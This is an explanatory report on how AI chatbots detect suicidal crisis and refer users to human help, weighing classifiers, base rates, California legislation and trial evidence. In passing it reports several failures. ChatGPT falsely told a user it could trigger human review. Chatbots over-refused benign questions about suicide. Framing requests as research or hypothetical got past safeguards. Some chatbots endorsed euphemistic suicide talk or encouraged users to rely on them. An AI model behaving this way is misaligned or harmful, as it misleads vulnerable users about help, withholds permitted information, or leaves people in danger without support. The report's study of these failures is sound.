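A keyword filter flags any message that contains a word or phrase on its list. It costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can check afterwards why it flagged a message. But matching words is a poor guide to meaning. A list that contains "want to die" flags "this commute makes me want to die" and misses "you won't have to put up with me much longer".

A classifier is a small AI model that sorts text into categories. People label many example messages as worrying or harmless, and training adjusts the model to match their labels. The classifier then scores each new message or stretch of conversation and flags any that score above a threshold the operator has chosen. It can catch worrying phrases that nobody thought to put on a list. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai for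 possible suicidal ideation and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it flags something, a banner appears with a helpline and other sources of human support.

A larger model can judge the conversation as a whole. The operator gives it the transcript and a written policy and has it assess whether the user seems to be in danger. It can connect a harmless-looking request in the eightieth message with a remark about losing a job in the third. Because it needs far more computing power than a classifier, an operator may run it only on conversations that a simpler method has flagged, and it then never assesses the ones that method missed.

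Signs of danger can also be spread over separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns, and distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. That score is good, but a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats.

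Human reviewers understand irony and slang, but they are few and slow. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate someone for OpenAI to notify in a crisis. Trained reviewers check each case before OpenAI sends a notice, and the company aims to complete the review within an hour. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Each stage of screening also misses some real emergencies. If a classifier, a larger model and a reviewer each forward 90% of the real emergencies that reach them, only about 73% get through all three.

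A chatbot may have no connection to the system that flags its conversations. Futurism reports that ChatGPT told a user that their conversation had triggered a critical moderation flag and that it could also trigger one manually. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, explained that ChatGPT has no access to that system and cannot start a human review. Someone in danger who reads such a message might wait for help that nobody has sent.

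### What counts as a crisis

All of these methods need a definition of what to detect. SB 243 does not explain how to tell when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation. AB 1988, the Californian bill on crisis pauses, is more exact. Its April 2026 version, reprinted in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026), defines a *credible crisis expression* as a user's statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. The operator must judge this "through contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". An operator could still use a keyword list as a first filter, but could not rely on it alone to make the decision.

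Clinicians use finer gradations. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, singles out the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) among the validated tools for assessing risk. The scale has five levels of suicidal ideation. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the bill, which does not mention the scale.

| C-SSRS level | What the person reports | Credible crisis expression? |
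|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Doubtful, since the person may have no desire to do themselves harm |
| 2. Non-specific active thoughts | Thoughts of killing oneself, with no method, intent or plan | Probably, as a "desire" |
| 3. Active thoughts with a method | Having considered a method, with no intent to act | Probably, as a "desire" |
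| 4. Active thoughts with some intent | Some intent to act, without a specific plan | Yes |
| 5. Active thoughts with a plan and intent | A plan worked out at least in part, and some intent to carry it out | Yes |

The C-SSRS records suicidal behaviour separately, including preparations, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and actual attempts. It also distinguishes suicidal behaviour from self-injury without any wish to die, which the bill does not do. The bill also covers threats to other people, which are outside the scale.

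A clinician using the C-SSRS asks direct questions, while a monitoring system usually has only what the user writes. If a user mentions thoughts of suicide and says nothing about a plan, a clinician would ask about one, whereas recording "level 2" from the chat alone means assuming there is none. An operator should therefore treat any level inferred from a chat as a minimum. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can also move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. They add that some professionals doubt whether anyone should label people by risk level at all.

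### Hard cases

Suppose a user pastes in a song lyric about killing oneself and then asks for the guitar chords. The lyric is no evidence of the user's own wishes, and a clinician would have no reason to record it on the C-SSRS. But if the user follows the lyric with "this is literally me tonight", they are applying the words to themselves, which suggests at least level 2 and probably meets the bill's definition.

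A crisis is harder to recognise in a conversation about fiction, because people can use fiction as cover. A novelist may spend weeks on a suicidal character without being in danger, but Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer who was actively suicidal and got past a chatbot's safeguards by presenting the questions as research. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the counselling service Crisis Text Line, describes an experiment in which a simulated user first made it clear that they were at high risk, then framed later requests as hypothetical or academic. Many models ignored the opening statement and soon provided the information requested. A fictional frame should therefore count as evidence of safety only if nothing else in the conversation suggests that the user is at risk.

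Dark humour such as "if this meeting doesn't end I'm going to die" does not reasonably indicate intent, and it would be absurd to record it as a wish to be dead. A joke about being dead by Christmas may be serious if the user repeats it every night for two weeks. Zuromski and colleagues leave open whether young people test a chatbot with milder statements before confiding in it. If some do, a chatbot that jokes back might discourage them from confiding. Asking whether the user is all right does little harm if they are joking, and their answer would give the detector more information than reanalysing the joke.

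A user worried about a friend might write, "She told me she wants to die, what do I say?" The message contains an alarming phrase but is not a credible crisis expression, because the user has no desire to hurt anyone. The friend may be at level 1 or higher, and the user needs advice on how to help her. An alert to the user's parents would reach the wrong family. However, some people who say they are asking for a friend are asking for themselves. Researchers who posed as a 13-year-old found that a chatbot often answered questions it had initially refused if they said the answers were for a friend or a presentation. A good reply to the worried user would also help a user who had invented the friend.

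When a teenager only hints at suicidal thoughts, each message may look innocent on its own. The teenager might mention being a burden one day, ask a few days later who would look after the dog, and then thank the chatbot for everything. The bill requires contextual analysis, which suggests that earlier messages can make the last one credible, even though the bill refers to "a statement" rather than a pattern. None of these hints fits a level on the C-SSRS until someone asks what the teenager means. Euphemism causes a similar problem. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues review, a simulated teenage girl said she wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea.

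The last case is a user who denies being suicidal when the chatbot asks. On the C-SSRS a "no" counts as an answer, although clinicians can also consider other information. People have reasons to lie about this, including fear of forced hospitalisation. Suppose the conversation so far suggests a 50% chance that the user is in danger, that half of users in danger would deny it, and that everyone else would truthfully deny it. After a denial, the chance that the user is in danger is still one in three. The chatbot should accept the denial if the only evidence was an ambiguous joke, but not if the user described a plan ten minutes earlier.

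### How many users are in crisis

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI does not seem to have released newer rates, but it reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that the rates have stayed the same and apply to all of those users.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Number at 1.2 billion users |
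|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

Some users belong in more than one row. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The user figure includes only people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out people with passive suicidal thoughts and teenagers who only hint at being suicidal.

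Small detection errors can distort the estimates because the events are rare. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand would flag 0.1% of users even if nobody were in danger, which is two-thirds of the reported 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

### Why most flags can be wrong

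Rarity causes the same problem for a system that has to respond to individuals. The system's *sensitivity* is the share of people in danger whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of everyone else whom it leaves alone. The following calculation uses a sensitivity of 90% and compares two specificities. All three rates are assumptions, not measurements of a real product.

| Among 1.2 billion weekly users | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
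|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| At risk and missed | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

Even if a system wrongly flags only 1% of users who are not at risk, most of the people it flags will not be at risk, because these users outnumber those at risk by more than 600 to one. OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

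A second flag on the same user adds limited information because the classifier's errors are not independent. A novelist whose suicidal character triggers the classifier on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday. If the errors were independent, a second flag at 99% specificity would raise the chance that the user is at risk from 12% to 92%, but the actual increase is smaller. A second method that uses different evidence, such as asking the user directly, should add more information than a repeat flag.

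### Different thresholds for different responses

Whether an operator should act on a flag with a 12% chance of being right depends on the action. Let *p* be the chance that the user is in danger, *B* the benefit of acting when they are, and *H* the harm of acting when they are not. Acting does more good than harm on average if *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently if *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

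The operator should set a separate cut-off for each response to a possible crisis, because a single cut-off would produce either too few helpline banners or far too many police visits. An unnecessary banner is a minor annoyance. If it does a hundredth as much harm as a needed banner does good, the operator should show one whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. An unnecessary police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and if it does as much harm as a needed visit does good, the chance must exceed 50%. The cut-offs for suspending the chat or telling a parent would usually fall between these.

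Existing practice partly follows this logic. Anthropic can let its classifier flag fiction because a flag only triggers a banner. OpenAI has people review automatic flags before it messages a trusted contact. It does the same before alerting parents, but accepts some false alarms there, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). Accepting false alarms is defensible for children if it is safe to tell the parent.

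The need for human review also limits how many users a system can practically flag. At 99% specificity, the system in the example flags 13.6 million users a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 28,000 full-time staff. Even at 99.9% specificity, it would take almost 6,000. An operator with a small team can review only the users with the highest scores, and some of those it doesn't review will be in danger.

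Refusing to talk about suicide is a poor response to a weak flag. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many chatbots refused even benign questions such as "What is suicide?". A student writing an essay can look elsewhere, but someone nervously raising the subject for the first time may not try again. It would be better for the chatbot to keep talking, but more carefully, which does little harm if the flag is wrong.

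### Accuracy in real and long conversations

Zuromski and colleagues found virtually no research on how well deployed consumer chatbots detect suicide risk in real time. Most studies instead send a chatbot one message written by a researcher and grade the reply. Chatbots do better when risk is obviously high or low than when it is intermediate or ambiguous. One study combined news of a personal setback with a request that was alarming only in that context, and chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time. A chatbot that replies badly may still have recognised the danger.

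Long conversations are also difficult because a filter that checks one message at a time cannot combine hints from several messages, and the model's own replies can drift as the conversation grows. Zuromski and colleagues cite one study in which unsafe content increased over successive turns. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged struggling to keep safeguards reliable over long conversations.

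In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of challenging long conversations about self-harm and suicide. In May 2026, it reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It did not give the starting scores, but a score above about 67% cannot rise by half, so the earlier model must have failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm cases in that test. The May test was evidently harder than the October one, and neither test measured how often ChatGPT detects a crisis in ordinary use.

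Outside tests of the alerts to parents give a less favourable picture. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count in its headline and reports that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its account-linking process. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier missed the messages, a reviewer judged that they did not justify an alert, or the accounts had not linked properly. An operator could settle this by publishing how many cases each stage passes on and how many of those prove to be real.

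### Recognising distress and predicting suicide

A chatbot that detected every suicidal statement would still be poor at predicting suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research that followed people over time. Known risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over those 50 years. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time over long periods, so the result does not rule out better predictions from many factors together. But it does show that a list of risk factors is a weak basis for deciding which users to interrupt.

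Past suicide attempts and self-harm are among the strongest predictors of suicide, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, but most AI systems have no access to that history. They quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at the American rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, around 3,200 would die in an average week. Even if all of them were among the 1.8 million users with signs of planning or intent, fewer than one in 500 of that group would die that week.

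This objection is strong against any system that claims to forecast who will die, but weaker against crisis detection, where the operator only has to recognise what a person has expressed. Someone who writes that they intend to kill themselves tonight needs help now, whether or not they would have survived the night without it. A detector should therefore rely mainly on the conversation. Raising a user's score for being male or a veteran would add little accuracy about tonight and would treat people as suspect because of their group.

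### The privacy objection

To find 1.8 million people in danger, an operator must search the conversations of 1.2 billion. Many people confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody is listening. If they learn that software scans every message and an employee may read some, those with the most to hide may say less, including people who fear a forced hospital stay or the police. Monitoring could then drive away the users it is meant to find. It also creates records of people's crises, which a hacker might steal or a court might demand. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, and that users often cannot tell how long a company keeps their disclosures or what it does with them.

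The operator's computers already process every message to answer it, so an automatic check can change the reply or display a helpline without notifying anyone else or leaving a record. Without such a check, a crisis may go unnoticed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

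This justifies automatic checks more than it justifies human review or alerts to people outside the company. At 99% specificity, sending every flag to a reviewer would expose the private conversations of 12 million people a week who were in no danger. An operator therefore needs stronger evidence before letting a person read a chat, and stronger evidence still before telling anyone outside the company. It can also limit what each person learns. For example, OpenAI's notices to trusted contacts give the general reason for concern but no transcript. For adults, OpenAI sends these notices only if the user has signed up for them.

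AB 1988 would make one of these limits harder to keep. The April 2026 version would require operators to document every credible crisis expression they detect, even when the only response is an on-screen warning. Regulators would need these records to check that the system works, and the bill keeps personal information out of the annual report to the state. But operators would still hold a record of each expression, and the April version sets no date for deleting it.

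## Referring the user to human help

Most operators respond to a crisis they recognise by referring the user to human help. This takes little effort and leaves the hardest part of the job to trained people. But a referral protects users only if they act on it, and Zuromski and colleagues note that nobody has publicly reported how often young people use the services that chatbots recommend.

### Four ways to refer someone

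Operators can leave the user with more or less of the work:

| What the operator provides | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|
| A hotline number, such as 988, the American suicide and crisis line | Leave the chat, call or text, and explain everything to a stranger |
| A one-tap link that opens the call or the text conversation | Tap it, wait for an answer, and explain everything to a stranger |
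| A handoff to a human helper | Agree to it and keep talking |
| Help in approaching someone the user trusts | Choose the person and send the message or start the conversation |

In a handoff, the operator connects the user to a counsellor, whereas a one-tap link leaves the user to make contact alone. Zuromski and colleagues list what an operator would have to settle first, including how a transfer begins, what happens when no counsellor is free, and who is liable. Crisis services could also lack the capacity. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's estimate implied that 1.2 million of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten had accepted a handoff, crisis services around the world would have had 120,000 more conversations a week. A handoff also needs the user's agreement, unlike an alert the operator decides to send to a parent or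 the police.

Helping a user approach someone they trust takes more conversation but does not depend on a crisis service. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) suggests that a chatbot could help the user think of a safe person, draft a short request for support, or rehearse saying something difficult. The chatbot should not assume that the obvious person is safe. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) quotes someone who had turned to AI because their boyfriend, their only support, was the problem.

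SB 243 requires only the simplest kind of referral. When a user expresses suicidal ideation or talks of self-harm, the operator's protocol must include a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or a crisis text line. Showing the service's number on the screen is enough. A chatbot that only persuaded the user to call a sister would not comply. Operators must tell the state each year how many referral notices they issued, which they can do without knowing whether anyone called.

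### The argument for referral

The case for referring a user in crisis rests on four premises:

1. The user sees the referral.
2. The user accepts it, meaning that they are willing to use it.
3. The user makes contact.
4. The contact helps.

All four steps have to succeed for the same person, so a weak step limits the value of the others. If 95 of every 100 users in crisis see a referral, 22% of those are willing to use it, half of the willing make contact, and 70% of those who make contact benefit, the referral helps about seven people. Showing it to all 100 would help less than one more, while doubling the share who are willing to use it would help about seven more. The 22% comes from the trial on the Koko app described below, and the other figures are made up for illustration.

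The argument also leaves out some effects. A referral might prompt someone to call a friend instead of the hotline, or it might feel like a dismissal and make things worse.

### Seeing the referral

General-purpose chatbots now almost always refer users to help in their first reply, at least when the user is explicit about being suicidal. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. In each opening message, the user plainly stated a wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intention to act, in wording adapted from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). The first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of those referrals named a specific resource.

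The result does not extend to indirect statements, which chatbots often fail to recognise. Nepal and colleagues also did not test products marketed as companions. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots rarely offered crisis resources unless the user asked. They also describe a study of 29 chatbots in which most gave emergency resources but often got the details wrong.

Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* that messages that never change are easy to get used to or ignore, especially in severe distress.

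### Accepting the referral

Many people in crisis don't want the help they are referred to. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied Koko, an app on which users help each other with stressful situations. Only 21.8% of users in crisis said they were "very likely" to use the services the app had just listed. The most common reasons for being reluctant were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

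The ResourceBot study recruited 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous week. When asked why they might not use a crisis line, 49 said it would not help and 26 said they could handle things on their own. Psychologists use the term "help negation" when suicidal people refuse help, and Nepal and colleagues note that willingness to seek help tends to fall as symptoms get worse. Operators should therefore expect refusals and plan for them.

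Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental-health problems. About half reported suicidal ideation in the past year. The results help explain why someone might tell a chatbot what they won't tell a person. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%). Fewer said that professional help was unaffordable (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%).

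At the time of the survey, 71.3% of these people were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 40.1% said that having nobody they trusted was a reason they turned to AI. The survey offered more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which may have raised the interpersonal total, and a sample of people who had already turned to AI can't represent everyone in distress. Still, many of these people knew where to find help but dreaded asking for it, and a phone number mainly helps people who don't know where to go.

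About one in five were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, whose husband has Alzheimer's, worried that nobody would watch him if the participant were hospitalized. Repeating the hotline number would not address that worry.

### Making contact

The most discouraging result comes from ResourceBot, a simple automated tool that offered crisis services, asked what might stop the person from using them, and replied with information about that obstacle. For two weeks, 74 participants answered several short surveys a day on their phones. Whenever someone rated their intention to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, the app could send ResourceBot, at most once a day. It did so 221 times, to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. A follow-up survey an hour later asked whether they had used a crisis resource, and none of the 165 completed surveys recorded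 any use.

The zero is less conclusive than it looks, partly because the 165 surveys came from at most 35 people. Even if 8% of such people would use a crisis resource, a sample of 35 would include no users about one time in twenty. An hour is also a short time to make a difficult call, and separate daily surveys recorded three uses of a resource, including one call to a crisis line. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the tool made no difference. But participants picked a service to look at from a standing list 199 times, which suggests many were interested enough to look but not to make contact.

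Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental-health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep. But 20% of respondents sought professional care after the conversation and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested.

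These people each recalled a single episode, and most were satisfied with the AI. Only four had been actively suicidal, so the rest did not necessarily need a hotline. We also cannot tell how many would have called a friend without the chatbot. Ajmani and colleagues argue that a chatbot should act as a bridge, making someone readier to approach another person while reducing any immediate danger. Their results are consistent with that idea, but they did not test it.

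People seem to follow up referrals from human counsellors more often. The German text service krisenchat is for people under 25, and its volunteer counsellors have backgrounds in fields such as psychology and social work. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) followed 247 of its users whose counsellors had advised them to seek further help. Within four weeks, 120 (48.6%) had contacted the recommended person or service. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals* (2026) cites an American study of a telephone lifeline, in which 44% of suicidal or crisis callers who received a referral went on to use mental-health care.

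These figures do not show that a person's referral works better than a chatbot's. krisenchat's users had already chosen to contact a human service, and they had four weeks to act instead of an hour. Counsellors mostly referred them to therapists, school psychologists and parents, not hotlines. The 247 users were only 13.2% of those who had received such advice. If none of the other 86.8% followed it, the rate among everyone advised would be about 6%.

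The counsellors' approach is still instructive. Baldofski and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old who first mentions an argument with her father and later discloses that he has hurt her. The counsellor asks what kind of help she wants and where she lives, explains her rights, finds a local women's association, and agrees with her on how to contact it. She has to make contact herself, but she leaves knowing whom to contact and how. Among the users who followed a recommendation, 44.2% said the chat had encouraged them to seek help.

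Whom the chatbot suggests may matter too. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, nine in ten participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but seeing that suggestion had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). The odds of contacting someone trusted were about twice as high among participants who had seen a chatbot suggest a friend, relative or peer. Participants reported both the suggestions and the contact from memory, and people with supportive friends may be more likely to get that suggestion and to act on it. Even so, the result is a reason to offer both kinds of referral, since mentioning a friend adds no expense for the operator.

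### Benefiting from the contact

Zuromski and colleagues report that human text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term and that young people find them helpful, but they say there is insufficient evidence that these services reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The researchers work for Crisis Text Line and have no obvious motive to understate its benefits, so the admission is credible. The evidence is also insufficient for most psychological treatments for suicidal young people.

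Crisis lines have disappointed some users. In the ResourceBot study, the 25 people who had ever called one rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average, and the 16 who had texted one rated it at 1.19. The study recruited only people with recent suicidal thoughts, so it probably missed many callers who had recovered. The ratings may therefore understate how helpful crisis lines are, but they explain why someone who has called before might refuse to call again.

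A service can also be too busy to help. Over about six months, krisenchat received 10,614 requests, and more than a third did not lead to a full counselling session because the user left, the user rejected the terms, or there were not enough counsellors. An operator that sends people to a crisis service should find out whether someone is likely to answer, particularly at night.

### What chatbots do after a refusal

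Nepal and colleagues focused their audit on what happens after a user refuses a referral. The simulated user declined each referral with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," until a reply contained no referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

On average, the chatbots kept recommending outside help through anywhere from 0.01 to 9.94 refusals, depending on the model. Eight of the 17 dropped the recommendation after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173, or 2.0%, asked what was stopping them. Three of the chatbots show how differently the models behaved:

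| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals sustained, on average | 9.94 | 8.17 | 0.01 |
| Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | 2.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Replies after a refusal that asked about barriers to help | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | 99.3% | 89.3% | 76.0% |

How persistently a chatbot recommends human help is, on its own, a poor measure of safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but rarely checked whether the user was in danger. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending it almost at once, but kept asking about the user's safety and recommended it again in three-quarters of conversations once the user had moved on. An evaluation of only the first reply would have rated the two about equally.

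The chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. The rank correlation was −0.80, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings. When a user declined a hotline, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That may comfort someone in the moment, but it also encourages a person who avoids people to rely on software.

In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer model persisted less than the older one in referring users to help, though the change was tiny in some pairs. Nepal and colleagues cannot say why. It is also unclear whether the newer models are worse in this respect, since nobody has established how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral. The response to severity is more worrying. Chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when a user announced an intention to die than when a user passively wished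 to be dead. Persistence depended far more on which chatbot was used than on how severe the user's statements were.

The simulated user had no history and gave the same refusals every time, while real people explain themselves and change their minds. The models also ran without a system prompt, and a consumer app might add instructions or a banner that changes the outcome.

### Trials of removing barriers

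The Koko trial is the main evidence that software can persuade reluctant users to contact a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of two versions of the app as they joined. When a classifier, sometimes with human moderators, judged that a post showed a crisis, both groups saw a list of crisis services. The treatment group also had to say how likely they were to use these services. Those who said they were not very likely to could choose from a menu of five common concerns and read a short reply to each. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police learned that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

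Several hours later, the app asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, the treatment group reported 23% more use. If that is a relative increase, and 30 of every 100 people would have used a service anyway, the few sentences of text in the extra step would raise that number to about 37, which would be a large benefit.

However, only 652 of the 1,580 users in the trial answered the follow-up, and they reported their own behaviour. The response rates were similar in the two groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely, but the result may not hold for users who did not answer. One of the researchers, Morris, co-founded Koko. The menu also left out a common reason for refusing help, users' belief that they are not really in danger, because the designers could not know whether a user was wrong about that.

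A later Dutch trial did not reproduce the effect on behaviour. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested people with severe suicidal thoughts who were taking a self-test on a helpline's website and were not very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone said what was holding them back. Half then got general advice, and the other half got a reply tailored to their answer, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could press a button that led to the helpline. In the tailored group, 33.1% pressed it, compared with 35.7% in the other group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

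The tailored group rated their likelihood of contacting the helpline later about a fifth of a point higher on a five-point scale. The helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they contacted it.

In the Koko trial, only the treatment group was asked what was stopping them from seeking help, while in the Dutch trial both groups were. The Dutch result is therefore evidence against the tailored reply, but it doesn't show whether asking the question helps. About a third of people in both Dutch groups used the link, whereas fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the contact page. The higher rate may be due to the question, the prominent button or differences between trial volunteers and ordinary users. ResourceBot, which adapted the Koko method, had almost no success with people who doubted that hotlines work and had mostly been in treatment before.

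### One refusal and three replies

Suppose a 26-year-old woman tells her companion chatbot late one evening that she has been thinking about killing herself but has no plan. The chatbot responds with concern and refers her to the 988 crisis line, but she says she would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

The chatbot could drop the subject. That respects her answer and avoids the irritation Ajmani's respondent described. She may also say more if she doesn't feel pushed. But it leaves the chatbot as her only support on a night when she needs more than that. The operator has probably met its duty under SB 243, since the law does not specify what should happen after a refusal.

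The chatbot could instead repeat the number, which is sensible if she has forgotten it or may change her mind in an hour. But by the fifth time she learns nothing new, and she may think the chatbot is trying to end the conversation. The operator could keep the number in a fixed place on the screen so the chatbot doesn't need to keep mentioning it.

Or the chatbot could ask what makes calling feel wrong. The question is useful because different answers call for different help:

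| What stands in the way | What the chatbot could offer |
|---|---|
| She is afraid of the police or a hospital | Accurate facts about what the service does and how rarely it sends anyone, without promising that it never will |
| She doesn't want to worry anyone | Help choosing one person and writing two lines to them |
| A hotline was no use last time | A text service, or a message to a therapist she already knows |
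| She thinks it isn't serious enough | An explanation that people can call before things become an emergency |
| She can't face speaking aloud | A text line, which ResourceBot users chose over a call by 81 to 19 |

Asking is also closer to what therapists do. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave the same two scripted scenarios to 17 therapists and several chatbots. The therapists asked for more detail about twice as often as the chatbots and made fewer than half as many suggestions. The chatbots date from May 2024, but the recent audit's 2.0% figure suggests that newer models still ask too little about what keeps users from getting human help.

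Asking seems the best of the three replies, although the evidence is modest and no trial has tested it in an AI companion. One risk is that an operator that profits from long sessions might welcome a reason to keep her talking. The chatbot should ask once or twice and then help with a concrete step. The operator should judge the method by whether people reach someone, not by how long they stay. If she won't answer, the chatbot can drop the subject for a while, keep checking that she is safe, and raise it again later.

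If she says she has the means and intends to act tonight, the chatbot should first urge her to contact emergency services, get near another person and move away from the means, and it should repeat this even if she objects. It can discuss her doubts about hotlines once she is safer.

### Whether to follow the user's preference

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked people to rank six possible replies to someone who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to act. The most popular reply acknowledged the person first and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about connecting the person to a human immediately, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last.

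People at higher risk were less keen on escalation. The researchers scored each person's preference for resources or a handoff over continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. The last figure is close to zero, so people at the highest risk had almost no preference either way on average. Participants were ranking replies to a hypothetical message, and may want something else in a real crisis.

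Operators have good reasons to follow the preference. A user who dislikes the response can close the app, or learn to hide suicidal thoughts from it. People who have been through earlier crises may also know things the operator doesn't, such as how a previous hospital stay went or who depends on them at home.

But the crisis may produce the preference. In one prominent theory of suicide, the belief that others would be better off without you contributes to the wish to die. Someone with that belief will want to avoid troubling other people, and a chatbot that goes along with that wish may leave the belief unchallenged. Varadarajan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people underestimated how willing others were to help, though it did not involve people in a suicidal crisis.

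A chatbot should therefore still offer human help, but the preference should shape how it does so. With an adult, it should acknowledge what they said before giving a phone number, and offer a handoff as a choice. Users seem to accept such suggestions. Of the people who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, 97.9% said that it should, including many who had chosen AI to avoid talking to anyone.

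A chatbot should defer less to a child's reluctance to seek help than to an adult's, but the child may still have a good reason for it. A third of the krisenchat users who had not followed a recommendation feared that their parents would find out. If a 14-year-old gives that reason, the chatbot can suggest a school psychologist or another trusted adult instead of insisting on a parent, who may be part of the problem.

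## Pausing the conversation

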